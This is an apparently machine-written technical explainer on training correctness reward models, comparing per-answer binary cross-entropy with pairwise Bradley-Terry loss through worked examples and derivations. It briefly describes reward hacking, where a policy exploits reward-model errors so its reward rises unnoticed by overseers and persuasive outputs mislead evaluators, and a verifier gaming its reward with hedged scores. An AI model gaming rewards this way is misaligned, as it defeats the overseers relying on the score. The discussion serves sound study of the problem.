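# Training reward models to judge single answers with binary cross-entropy

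## Correctness reward models and the data they learn from

A reward model is a trained model that assigns a number to an answer. Engineers use the number to pick one answer out of several, to hold back answers that are probably wrong, or to train another model. In work on language models, the reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. It reads a query (the question and any context that comes with it) and one complete answer. Its raw output is the score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists final-answer correctness, human preference and task-specific quality among the things a score can stand for. In a correctness reward model, the score stands for correctness, and a simple conversion turns it into a probability that the answer is right for its query.

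Two queries illustrate the model's task, with four answers sampled from a language model for each. Query A asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and the answers are 11, 13, 15 and 17. Query B asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the answers are 13, 21, 23 and 27. An answer's correctness label is 1 if the answer is correct for its query and 0 otherwise.

| Query | Sampled answers, with correctness labels | Pass rate |
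|---|---|---|
| A: a prime between 10 and 20 | 11 (1), 13 (1), 15 (0), 17 (1) | 0.75 |
| B: a prime between 20 and 30 | 13 (0), 21 (0), 23 (1), 27 (0) | 0.25 |

The pass rate is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Query A has several correct answers, including 19, which was not sampled. The answers 15, 21 and 27 are wrong because they are divisible by 3. The answer 13 is prime but outside the range for query B, so its label is 1 under A and 0 under B. A model that sees only the answer, without the query, cannot predict both labels correctly.

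### What people use the score for

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which a program samples N answers to a query, scores each one and keeps the answer with the highest score. On query B, with N = 4, it succeeds if the correct answer, 23, outscores 13, 21 and 27 by any margin. It cannot succeed if all N samples are wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with 100 sampled solutions to each grade-school problem.

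An engineer can also set a threshold and have the system decline to answer when even its best answer scores below it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, chose the threshold so that their system declined 30% of the problems, and the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. (The reward model in that test had learned from human labels on each reasoning step, which is richer supervision than one label per answer.)

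In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score becomes the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In a simple version of this loop, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions for each problem, trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one, and repeated the cycle. Answers can also be images. In *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), a trained scorer supplies the reward for an image generator.

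The errors of a reward model matter most in this last use, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose a reward model gives any prime a high score on query B and ignores the range. A policy trained on this score will answer 13 more and more often. Its average reward will rise, which will look like progress to anyone who watches only the reward. The people overseeing the training rely on the reward model because they cannot read every sampled answer, so errors it fails to catch can go unnoticed.

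Liu and colleagues call this failure reward hacking, in which the policy finds shortcuts that raise the reward without doing the task. The survey also cites work by Wen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more persuasive, and human evaluators then accepted incorrect responses more often. The problem can also occur without training the policy against the reward model. When Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to choose among increasing numbers of samples, the share of problems solved rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. They suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that happen to score well.

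### Correctness labels and preference labels

A correctness label applies to a single answer, while a preference label records which of two answers to the same query is better. For essays or advice, where "correct" has no clear meaning, preferences may be the only labels that people can sensibly give, and most reward models for general chat learn from them.

Correctness labels and preference labels carry different information. Under query A, 11 and 17 are both correct, so someone who has to prefer one must go by something else, such as the explanation that came with it. Under query B, 21 and 27 are both wrong, but a preference for 21 would not show that. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one turns correctness labels into preferences, giving three pairs for each query. However, no number of comparisons between answers can by itself establish that any of them is correct.

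In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for evaluation. They point out that most benchmarks for reward models measure how often the better of two answers gets the higher score, whereas training reasoning models depends on judging a single answer right or wrong. Their benchmark measures how well reward models judge single answers.

Correctness labels can be used to train a reward model with or without pairing the answers. Pairs built from these labels can be used with the Bradley-Terry loss, the standard loss for preference data, which depends only on the difference between two scores. But Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that a model learning to predict correctness doesn't need pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each of the eight answers in the table is already a training example on its own.

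### Where correctness labels come from

The easiest way to get correctness labels is to compare each answer with a reference answer. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues released and Uesato and colleagues also used, every final answer is an integer, so a program can compare two strings. Rule-based checking is less reliable for other formats. On VerifyBench, the rule-based checker math-verify agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of numeric answers but only 8.6% of free-text ones. Matching against a single reference also fails when a query has several correct answers. For the prime queries, a stored reference of 11 would cause 13 and 17 to be marked wrong, so the program should test whether the answer has the requested property instead.

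For code, unit tests determine the label. They run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and the label is 1 if every test passes.

Human graders can label answers that no program can check, but their labels take work to collect and check. Uesato and colleagues showed graders a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then removed about 20% of the data because some graders agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous, leaving 1,560 graded solutions. Yan and colleagues gave each answer to at least two annotators and added a third when they disagreed.

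The remaining source is a grading model, which is a general language model prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, usually with the reference answer alongside. In the 2025 VerifyBench tests, GPT-4o matched the human labels 93.15% of the time, compared with 45.9% for math-verify. On a harder set built from cases where strong models had disagreed, GPT-4o's agreement was 72.6%. Much of a grading model's accuracy comes from the reference answer. Without it, Llama-4-Scout's accuracy on the ordinary set fell from 90.01% to 73.95%.

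That drop is relevant to why people train reward models when checkers already exist. A checker needs a reference answer or a set of tests, which a new question from a user doesn't include. A reward model learns from queries that have labels and then scores answers to queries that have none. Sometimes it replaces a checker that could in principle run. For example, *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model that scores the work of software-engineering agents without executing any code.

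Papers use the word "verifier" for different things. Cobbe and colleagues use it for the learned model. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses it for the procedure that returns the final 0 or 1, and treats the reward model as only a proxy for that procedure, possibly a noisy one.

### Logit, sigmoid and log loss

The sigmoid function converts the score s, which can be any real number, into a probability between 0 and 1: σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. Higher scores always give higher probabilities, so the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

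The logit reverses the sigmoid, converting a probability into the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so its logit is ln 3, or about 1.10; a probability of 0.25 has a logit of about −1.10. When a paper calls a reward model's raw score a logit, the sigmoid of that score is meant to be read as a probability.

Log loss penalizes a model based on the probability it gave to the true label. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If an answer is correct and the model gave it a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.61. The loss has no upper limit, so one confident error can add more loss than many hesitant ones. For a label with two values, log loss is the same as binary cross-entropy.

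### The first correctness reward models

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2021. They trained a generator on the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems for only two passes, because longer training made its samples too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem, labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a verifier for one pass over these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the verifier estimated the probability that the solution was correct. They also continued to train it on ordinary next-token prediction at the same time. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, but with the full set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator.

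This work lists mean squared error as the loss in its table of settings, although later accounts often trace binary cross-entropy back to it. Mean squared error uses the squared gap between the predicted probability and the label, which can never exceed 1, even when the model is confidently wrong. A single remark in an appendix reports that cross-entropy made a negligible difference on one dataset, but it gives no figures.

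Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the name "outcome-supervised reward model" the following year to distinguish such a model from a process-supervised one, which learns whether the reasoning so far is correct. For their outcome model, they trained a language model to write the token "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, without adding a separate scoring layer. Every step of a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer matched the reference. Language models ordinarily learn to predict a token by minimising its log loss, so this is effectively binary cross-entropy.

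Uesato and colleagues also found that solutions with correct final answers can contain wrong reasoning. One solution, from a model trained only to reach correct final answers, gets the right number of face masks, 12, by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". Human raters found a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of such a model's solutions that ended in the right answer, even after an outcome reward model had picked the best of 96. Training the policy against the outcome reward model, instead of directly against the final answer, lowered this to 5.5%. The raters often disagreed (the ranges are 2.1 to 22.8% and 2.6 to 8.4%), so the size of the gap is uncertain. The likely reason for the gap is that the outcome model's predictions agreed with human labels of the reasoning 85% of the time, but with its own final-answer labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because a bad step is easier to recognise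 than a wrong total. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to math, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

By the time of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the method was settled. Researchers sampled a fixed number of solutions per problem, trained the model to predict whether each was correct, and used its prediction at the final token as the score. Lambert describes that paper's loss as cross-entropy on every token, without the next-word prediction that Cobbe and colleagues had added.

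*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Qualcomm AI Research, 2026) reuses the generator as the scorer so that both fit on a phone-class device. The method appends a short question to each answer about whether the solution is correct, and a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid turns the model's internal state into a score. The training data are 16 sampled answers to each of about 7,300 competition-math questions, labeled using the known final answers, and the loss is binary cross-entropy. At test time, the method adds up the scores of the samples that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. With two samples per question, this weighted vote reached 72.7% accuracy on the MATH500 test set, against 70.0% for a plain majority vote, which cannot break a tie between two different answers. With eight samples, the accuracies were 78.2% and 77.5%, a gap about as large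 as the variation between random draws.

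## Training on one query and one answer at a time

Most of the reward models described so far learn by repeating the same small step many thousands of times. Each step uses one query, one answer and one correctness label, c. For example, query B asks for a prime between 20 and 30, so the answer 13 has the label c = 0.

### From text to loss

A program joins the query and the answer into one text, such as "Give a prime number between 20 and 30. Answer: 13", and splits it into tokens. For each token, the language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that depends on that token and all the tokens before it. Because the query comes first, the hidden state at the end of the answer can reflect both that 13 is prime and that the range starts at 20.

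The scalar head turns this last hidden state, h, into the score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Only w and b are new parameters, and the rest of the network comes from the pretrained language model. Programs usually process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones to equal length, so Lambert's code for scoring whole answers finds the last token that isn't padding before applying the head.

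The sigmoid converts s into the probability p, and the per-sample loss compares p with the label:

L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

This is log loss written as one formula, where the label c determines which term applies. Suppose the untrained head gives the incorrect answer 13 a score of 0.4. Then p is 0.60 and the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.91. If the score were 4, p would be 0.98 and the loss would be 4.02.

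Substituting the sigmoid into the loss gives an equivalent formula in terms of the score, L = log(1 + eˢ) − c·s. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) calls this version the logistic loss. For a wrong answer, c = 0, and log(1 + eˢ) is almost equal to s when s is large, so a score of 4 gives a loss of about 4. Training code normally computes the loss from the score rather than from p, because at a score of 40 a computer rounds p to exactly 1 and log(1 − p) is undefined.

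### The gradient

To reduce the loss, the training program needs to know how the loss changes when the score changes. The chain rule gives the answer in three lines:

- dL/dp = −c/p + (1 − c)/(1 − p) = (p − c) / (p(1 − p))
- dp/ds = p(1 − p)
- dL/ds = p − c

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the gradient is the prediction minus the label. The update should lower the score when the gradient is positive and raise it when the gradient is negative.

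| Score s | Probability p | Loss if correct | Gradient if correct | Loss if incorrect | Gradient if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.40 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used by default, lacks this cancellation. Its gradient is 2(p − c)p(1 − p). For an incorrect answer, this is 0.29 at a score of 0.4 but only 0.03 at a score of 4, so the model gets almost no correction on the answers where it is most confidently wrong. Cross-entropy corrects those answers the most, but a wrong label on an easy example can therefore cause a large update in the wrong direction.

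The gradient for the head's weights is (p − c)h, and backpropagation also carries the error p − c into the network that produced h. All examples share these weights, so if the hidden states for 13 under query A and query B were nearly identical, lowering the score under B would also lower it under A, where 13 is correct. The two labels would produce opposing updates until the network learned to give the two texts different hidden states.

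### Where the loss reaches its minimum

Every label is 0 or 1, but the true probability that an answer is correct can lie in between when the input does not determine the label. For 13 under query B, the input does determine it, and the probability is 0. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to check individual sentences in machine-written chest X-ray reports. The model reads the clinical notes and the report but not the X-ray, so the same sentence can be true of one patient and false of another whose notes look the same. The best possible prediction is then the share of such cases in which the sentence is true.

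Call this share q, and suppose that q = 0.7. The proof that the loss favours p = 0.7 takes three steps.

1. Average the loss over the possible labels. A fraction q of the cases cost −log p and the rest cost −log(1 − p), so the expected loss is R(p) = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].
2. Differentiate with respect to p. The result is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).
3. Look at the sign. The denominator is always positive, so R falls while p is below q and rises once p is above it. The only minimum is at p = q.

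With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Even the best prediction has an expected loss of 0.61 because the labels themselves vary. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) splits the expected loss into the sum of the label's entropy, which no prediction can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are equal. At p = 0.9, the divergence adds 0.15.

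The same proof shows that expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is also smallest at p = q. Statisticians call losses with this property strictly proper. Cobbe and colleagues were therefore training towards the same probability as later work that used cross-entropy, which fits their remark that the choice of loss made little difference.

The result assumes an average over unlimited data and a model that can choose p separately for every input, and real training meets neither condition.

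A reward model needs enough data to learn accurate probabilities. Each query and answer usually appear together only once in a training set, with one label. A model that memorises the set can drive its training loss towards zero by pushing every score towards plus or minus infinity. It learns to output intermediate probabilities, such as 0.7, only if it treats similar examples alike. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) says that cross-entropy's guarantee is far from being reached when data are scarce. To limit overfitting, many engineers train reward models for only one pass over the data, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* did for its outcome model.

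Minimizing cross-entropy can give miscalibrated probabilities if the model isn't flexible enough. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Each input is a single number. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and inputs with label 1 from −1 to 3, with equal numbers of each. Between −1 and 1 the true probability is exactly 0.5, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its best fit is too low on the left of the overlap and too high on the right, however much data it gets. A scalar head on a frozen language model is also a logistic regression, with the hidden state as its input. Training the whole network makes the model much more flexible.

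Błasiok and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the model to match q everywhere. A model's output probabilities are close to calibrated, meaning they roughly match observed frequencies, if no smooth adjustment of them would reduce the expected loss by much. They suggest that large networks often satisfy this condition because training would already have made such an easy improvement.

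**Labels from the same distribution.** The probability q depends on which answers the generator produces and how the labeller judges them. Suppose a reward model can't tell whether a certain kind of algebra step is valid. Its best estimate is the share of such steps that were valid in training, and that share may be different for a stronger generator. Rebalancing the data also changes q. *Let's Verify Step by Step* kept the natural mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, while *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) always used equal numbers of each for training. If a checker makes systematic mistakes, the model learns the probability that the checker will accept the answer.

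### The training loop

The whole procedure fits in a short algorithm:

1. For each training query, sample N answers from the generator.
2. Check each answer and store the triple (query, answer, c).
3. Load a pretrained language model and attach a scalar head.
4. Shuffle the triples and divide them into batches.
5. For each triple in a batch, join the query and answer, run the network, and compute s and L.
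6. Average the losses over the batch, compute the gradients, and update the head and the network.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the model has seen every triple once.
8. Measure the loss on queries kept out of training.

No training step compares two answers, so answers to the same query can fall in different batches. If all N answers sampled for a query are wrong, they still provide N usable examples.

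The starting model in step 3 can be the generator itself. Cobbe and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They suggested that a verifier scores the generator's answers better if it already models how those answers are written. Their verifier also did better when its training included next-word prediction.

### A prediction after every token

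The head can produce a score at every token of the answer. Lambert writes the loss as an average over the T tokens of the answer, with the same label each time:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ [c log pₜ + (1 − c) log(1 − pₜ)]

The loss excludes the query's tokens. At each answer token the gradient is (pₜ − c)/T, so the update raises every score in a correct answer and lowers every score in an incorrect one, including the scores before the first mistake.

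The loss at each token has the same form as before, but the prediction means something different. Partway through an answer, the model has read only the query and the text so far, so the best prediction is the probability that an answer with this beginning will be correct once the generator finishes it. At the start of an answer to query B, when the text doesn't yet indicate whether the answer will be correct, that probability is the pass rate, 0.25. After a complete answer, it is the probability that that answer is correct, which is why *Let's Verify Step by Step* used the score at the final token.

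Cobbe and colleagues found that the per-token version learned more slowly at first, because predicting from partial answers is harder. It still finished ahead of the single-score version, which soon began to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. But part of the benefit seems to be ordinary protection against overfitting. When they randomly switched off 20% of the network's connections during training (a method called dropout), the single-score version did about as well as the per-token version.

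Lambert also describes a version that averages the token scores and then applies the sigmoid once, giving one loss per answer. Averaging the token probabilities gives a different result. With token scores of 0 and 4, the average score is 2 and p is 0.88, whereas the token probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74.

### The probability of a "yes" token

A language model has an output layer that computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a reward model can use this layer instead of a new head. Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the query and answer, and train the model to produce "Yes" for correct answers and "No" for incorrect ones. The reward model's output is the probability of "Yes".

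If only these two tokens are allowed, this is the same loss as before. Write z₁ for the logit of "Yes" and z₀ for the logit of "No". The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives

p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀))) = σ(z₁ − z₀)

The score s is therefore z₁ − z₀. Logits of z₁ = 2.4 and z₀ = 2.0 give s = 0.4 and p = 0.60, and the loss for an incorrect answer is again 0.91. The gradient with respect to s is still p − c, and the expected loss is still lowest when p equals the true probability that the answer is correct.

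Using the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as the score, instead of adding a new scalar head, changes the starting point for training. Each token's logit is ordinarily the product of the hidden state with that token's weights, so the difference between two logits is also a linear function of the hidden state. In effect, the model has a scalar head whose weights are those for "Yes" minus those for "No". These weights already reflect how the words are used in ordinary text, whereas a new head has to learn to recognize correctness from scratch.

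In standard language-model training, the model also assigns probability to tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.57, "No" has 0.38 and all other tokens share 0.05. For an incorrect answer, the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Of this, 0.92 is the binary loss and 0.05 is a penalty for the probability assigned to other tokens. The penalty shrinks as the model learns to answer only "Yes" or "No". Thomas and colleagues avoid it by restricting the output to the tokens "0" and "1" and applying binary cross-entropy, so the equivalence is exact in their case.

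Zhang and colleagues found that the yes-token version performed about as well as a scalar score or slightly better, as the algebra would suggest. The two designs were especially similar because their scalar score was itself the logit of a special vocabulary token passed through a sigmoid. The yes-token version also lets the same model keep learning to write solutions with the same kind of loss. Training on solution-writing examples improved verification on all their tasks, although too many of these examples made it worse.

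Later systems keep the design but change the model's input or how often it judges. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) adds a reference answer to the input and uses the model's confidence as a graded reward for reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores each reasoning step by the probability of a special "no error" token and multiplies the scores. The product falls quickly in long solutions, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. This method also requires a label for every step.

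### A written rationale before the verdict

A scalar head and a yes token both judge an answer in a single pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to write out a check of the solution before it answers "Yes" or "No". In one of their examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for bundling. One solution misses the word "each" and puts the bundle price at $8 instead of $16. The scalar model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the model that wrote out a check identified the error and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

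The training data must now include rationales. For the math problems, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those whose verdict matched the correctness label. This filter is weak because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so they also gave Gemini a reference solution, which they left out when training the verifier. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) filters more strictly, keeping a rationale only if its verdict on every step matches the human label, and trains on just 1,000 rationales.

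The loss is still log loss, but it now covers every token of the rationale as well as the verdict. The probability of "Yes" depends on which rationale the model writes, so Zhang and colleagues sample 32 rationales for each answer and average the probabilities. In principle, averaging over all possible rationales would still give the true probability of correctness in the filtered training data, because a model that predicts the right frequency for each pair of rationale and verdict also predicts the right frequency for each verdict. But the model has to learn far more to do this, and scoring an answer takes 32 written rationales instead of one short pass.

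The gains were clearest on problems harder than those in training. When verifiers trained only on grade-school math chose among 32 solutions to each college-level question, the rationale model chose correctly on 56.1% of questions and the scalar model on 53.0%. On elementary questions, the figures were 91.1% and 90.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a rationale before judging, because the rationale model was also trained on Gemini's explanations, while the scalar model was trained only on labels.

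More recent work often uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write a verdict, which removes the need for example rationales. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains one model to solve problems and grade its own solutions, using each solution's original reward as the correct grade. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains on the same triples of query, answer and label as the loop above, and rewards the model when its written judgment matches the label.

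This reward has a different optimum from log loss, even though the data are the same. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct. A model that writes "correct" with probability p gets an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, so it does best by always writing "correct". The same is true if the answer's probability of being correct is 0.9. The model's verdict therefore shows only whether that probability is above or below one half, whereas log loss would lead the model to predict 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

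Asking for a numerical score does not necessarily solve this. In *$V_1$* (2026), the verifier reads answers in pairs but scores each one separately, and its reward depends on how close each score is to that answer's label. Without further restrictions, the verifier learned to give everything a safe middle score such as 0.5. *$V_1$* therefore gives no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the label. This pushes the verifier to score near 0 or 1, but a score of 0.6 earns nothing even when 0.6 is the true probability.

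All these designs remain in use. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested scalar heads, token probabilities and written judgments on preference data, where the response that fits the user's stated style should score above the others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly with a token-probability method and 43.8% when it judged each response separately in writing. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because written scores take few distinct values and the test counts a tie as a failure.

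## How pairwise training differs

With correctness labels, each training example for the Bradley-Terry loss, or pairwise loss, is one correct and one incorrect answer to the same query. The network scores each of them separately, as before, and the loss combines the two scores:

L = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the score of the correct answer and s₂ the score of the incorrect one. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons of any kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) starts by giving each item a positive strength. The probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 0.75. Writing each strength as eˢ, where s is the item's score, turns this fraction into σ(s₁ − s₂). The pairwise loss is therefore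 the negative log of the probability that the correct answer wins.

Write d for the gap s₁ − s₂. The gradients are:

- dL/ds₁ = −(1 − σ(d))
- dL/ds₂ = 1 − σ(d)

The gradients of the pairwise loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, and their size is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. Suppose that under query B the correct answer, 23, scores 1 and the incorrect answer, 13, scores 2. Then d, the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, is −1, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the score of 23 and lowers the score of 13 with a gradient of size 0.73. If 23 scored 4 higher than 13, the size would be only 0.02.

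### Scores without a zero point

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so many different pairs of scores give the same loss. In each row below, the answer 23 scores exactly 1 higher than the answer 13.

| Score of 23 (correct) | Score of 13 (incorrect) | σ of each score | Pairwise loss | Sum of the two per-sample losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.31 | 4.02 |
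| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| −4 | −5 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.31 | 4.02 |

The scores in the first row correspond to a probability of correctness near 1 for both answers, and those in the last row to a probability near 0 for both. The per-sample loss heavily penalises the mistake in each of these rows, but the pairwise loss is the same in all three rows.

Let b(x) be a query offset, a part of the score that depends only on the query. Adding it to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, since (s₁ + b(x)) − (s₂ + b(x)) = s₁ − s₂. The loss and its gradients with respect to the scores therefore stay the same, however much b(x) varies between queries. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for rankings of any number of answers as well as for pairs. It also proves that two rewards that differ only by a query offset have the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning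 with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A score of 2 from a model trained this way means that the answer has a 0.88 probability of beating an answer to the same query that scores 0. This is not the probability that the answer is correct, since both answers could be wrong. Each query's scores also still have an offset after training. It depends on the network's starting weights and on updates made for other queries, but no term in the loss ties it to the query's pass rate. This matters whenever an engineer applies one threshold to many queries.

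### From correctness to comparisons

When both losses use correctness labels, their best solutions are exactly linked. Take two answers to one query whose labels the text does not fully determine. The first is correct with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their logits are l₁ and l₂. Assume that the two labels are independent given the query and both answers.

1. The probability that only the first answer is correct is p₁(1 − p₂). The probability that only the second is correct is (1 − p₁)p₂.
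2. If exactly one is correct, the probability that it is the first is p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].
3. Divide the top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each p/(1 − p) is the odds of being correct, which equals e to the power of the logit. The fraction becomes e^(l₁) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₂)), or σ(l₁ − l₂).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's odds of being correct as its strength. If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being correct, their odds are 9 and 1.5, so the first is the correct one in 6 out of 7 pairs with exactly one correct answer. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.14 (odds of 1 and 1/6) give the same result. Pairwise data therefore cannot distinguish these two cases, even though an answer that is right 90% of the time should be treated quite differently from one that is right half the time.

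*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives the same derivation for exams. In the Rasch model, a candidate of ability λ passes a test of difficulty δ with probability σ(λ − δ). If exactly one of two candidates passes, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that it was the first candidate depends only on the gap in ability. A query's difficulty cancels in the same way when the program compares two answers to that query.

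Expected log loss is lowest at the true probability, so the best per-sample score is the answer's logit l, and the best score gap for a correct-incorrect pair is l₁ − l₂. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with either loss therefore gives the same score differences between answers to a query. Per-sample training also sets each score to l, while pairwise training leaves it at l + b(x), where b(x) is an arbitrary offset shared by all answers to query x. The differences are not distorted by leaving out pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, because the derivation already assumes that exactly one is correct.

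The assumption of independence often fails. A correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem end in different numbers, so they could never both match the reference. Suppose one has a 0.6 probability of being right and the other 0.3. If exactly one is right, the probability that it is the first is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, whereas the formula for independent labels gives 0.78. The best gap between the scores would then be 0.69 under pairwise training and 1.25 under per-sample training. In this case, the best pairwise scores follow the logarithm of the probability instead of its logit. Both rise with the probability, so the two objectives still rank the answers in the same order, but with different gaps between the scores.

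### Matched patients and matched answers

Medical statisticians used this calculation decades before anyone applied it to language models. In a matched case-control study, researchers match each patient who has a disease (the case) with one or more people who don't (the controls) but are similar in age or some other respect. They then compare past exposures within each matched set. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* writes the log odds of disease as α + uβ. Here α is the baseline of the matched set, u lists a person's exposures, and β contains the effects the researchers want to estimate. Conditioning on each set containing exactly one case removes α. For a pair with a single exposure, *Addressing data privacy in matched studies via virtual pooling* gives the likelihood as e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₀)), where u₁ belongs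 to the case and u₀ to the control. This equals σ(βu₁ − βu₀).

The parts of the two problems correspond one to one:

| Matched study | Pairwise reward model |
|---|---|
| Matched set | Query |
| Case | Correct answer |
| Control | Incorrect answer |
| Exposures u | Hidden state h |
| Effects β | Weights w of the scalar head |
| Baseline α of the set | Query offset b(x) |

The method is called conditional logistic regression, and Breslow and Day (1980) explain it in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets* for one or more controls per case. They note that with a single control, it reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two people's exposures, with no constant term and a positive outcome for every pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore a binary cross-entropy whose input is the difference between two hidden states and whose label is always 1.

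One of their examples uses 63 pairs of women from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer. In 29 pairs, only the woman with cancer had taken oestrogens, and in 3 pairs, only the control had. The estimated odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.67. The other 31 pairs don't affect the estimate because both women in each pair had the same history of oestrogen use. Likewise, in pairwise training, a pair of answers with the same hidden state doesn't affect the weights of a scalar head, whatever their labels are.

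Breslow and Day also point out that a matched study cannot measure the effect of the matching variable itself. If the two women in each pair are the same age, the data can't show how age affects the risk, though they can still show whether the effect of another risk factor changes with age. In the same study, the odds ratio for gall-bladder disease was 7.0 in women under 70 and 1.5 in older women, although there were too few pairs to establish a difference. Similarly, pairwise training cannot teach a reward model how often a query's answers are correct, but it can teach the model that a property of an answer counts in the answer's favour under one query and against it under another.

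The conditional method avoids a bias that appears when analysts estimate every baseline separately. For matched pairs, ordinary logistic regression with a free α for each pair estimates the square of the correct odds ratio. For the oestrogen data, that would be about 93 instead of 9.67. The bias shrinks as the sets grow, and Breslow and Day put it at about 4% for a true odds ratio of 2 with 10 cases and 10 controls in each set. A per-sample reward model has no separate parameter for each query and must infer the baseline from the query's text. The comparison therefore suggests a risk only if the network is large enough and trains long enough to memorise a baseline for each training query.

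For more than two answers, the full conditional likelihood is the probability that the answers labeled correct are the correct ones, given how many are correct. For query B, where only 23 is correct out of four answers, it is the exponential of that answer's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. For query A, the sum runs over the four possible sets of three correct answers. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of answers, reaching about 10²⁹ for 100 answers when half are correct. Training on separate pairs avoids this sum but treats comparisons that share an answer as if they were unrelated.

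### How many pairs the labels give

A query with N answers, k of them correct, gives k(N − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Queries A and B each give 3 pairs. A query whose answers are all correct or all incorrect gives none, so it can't contribute to pairwise training.

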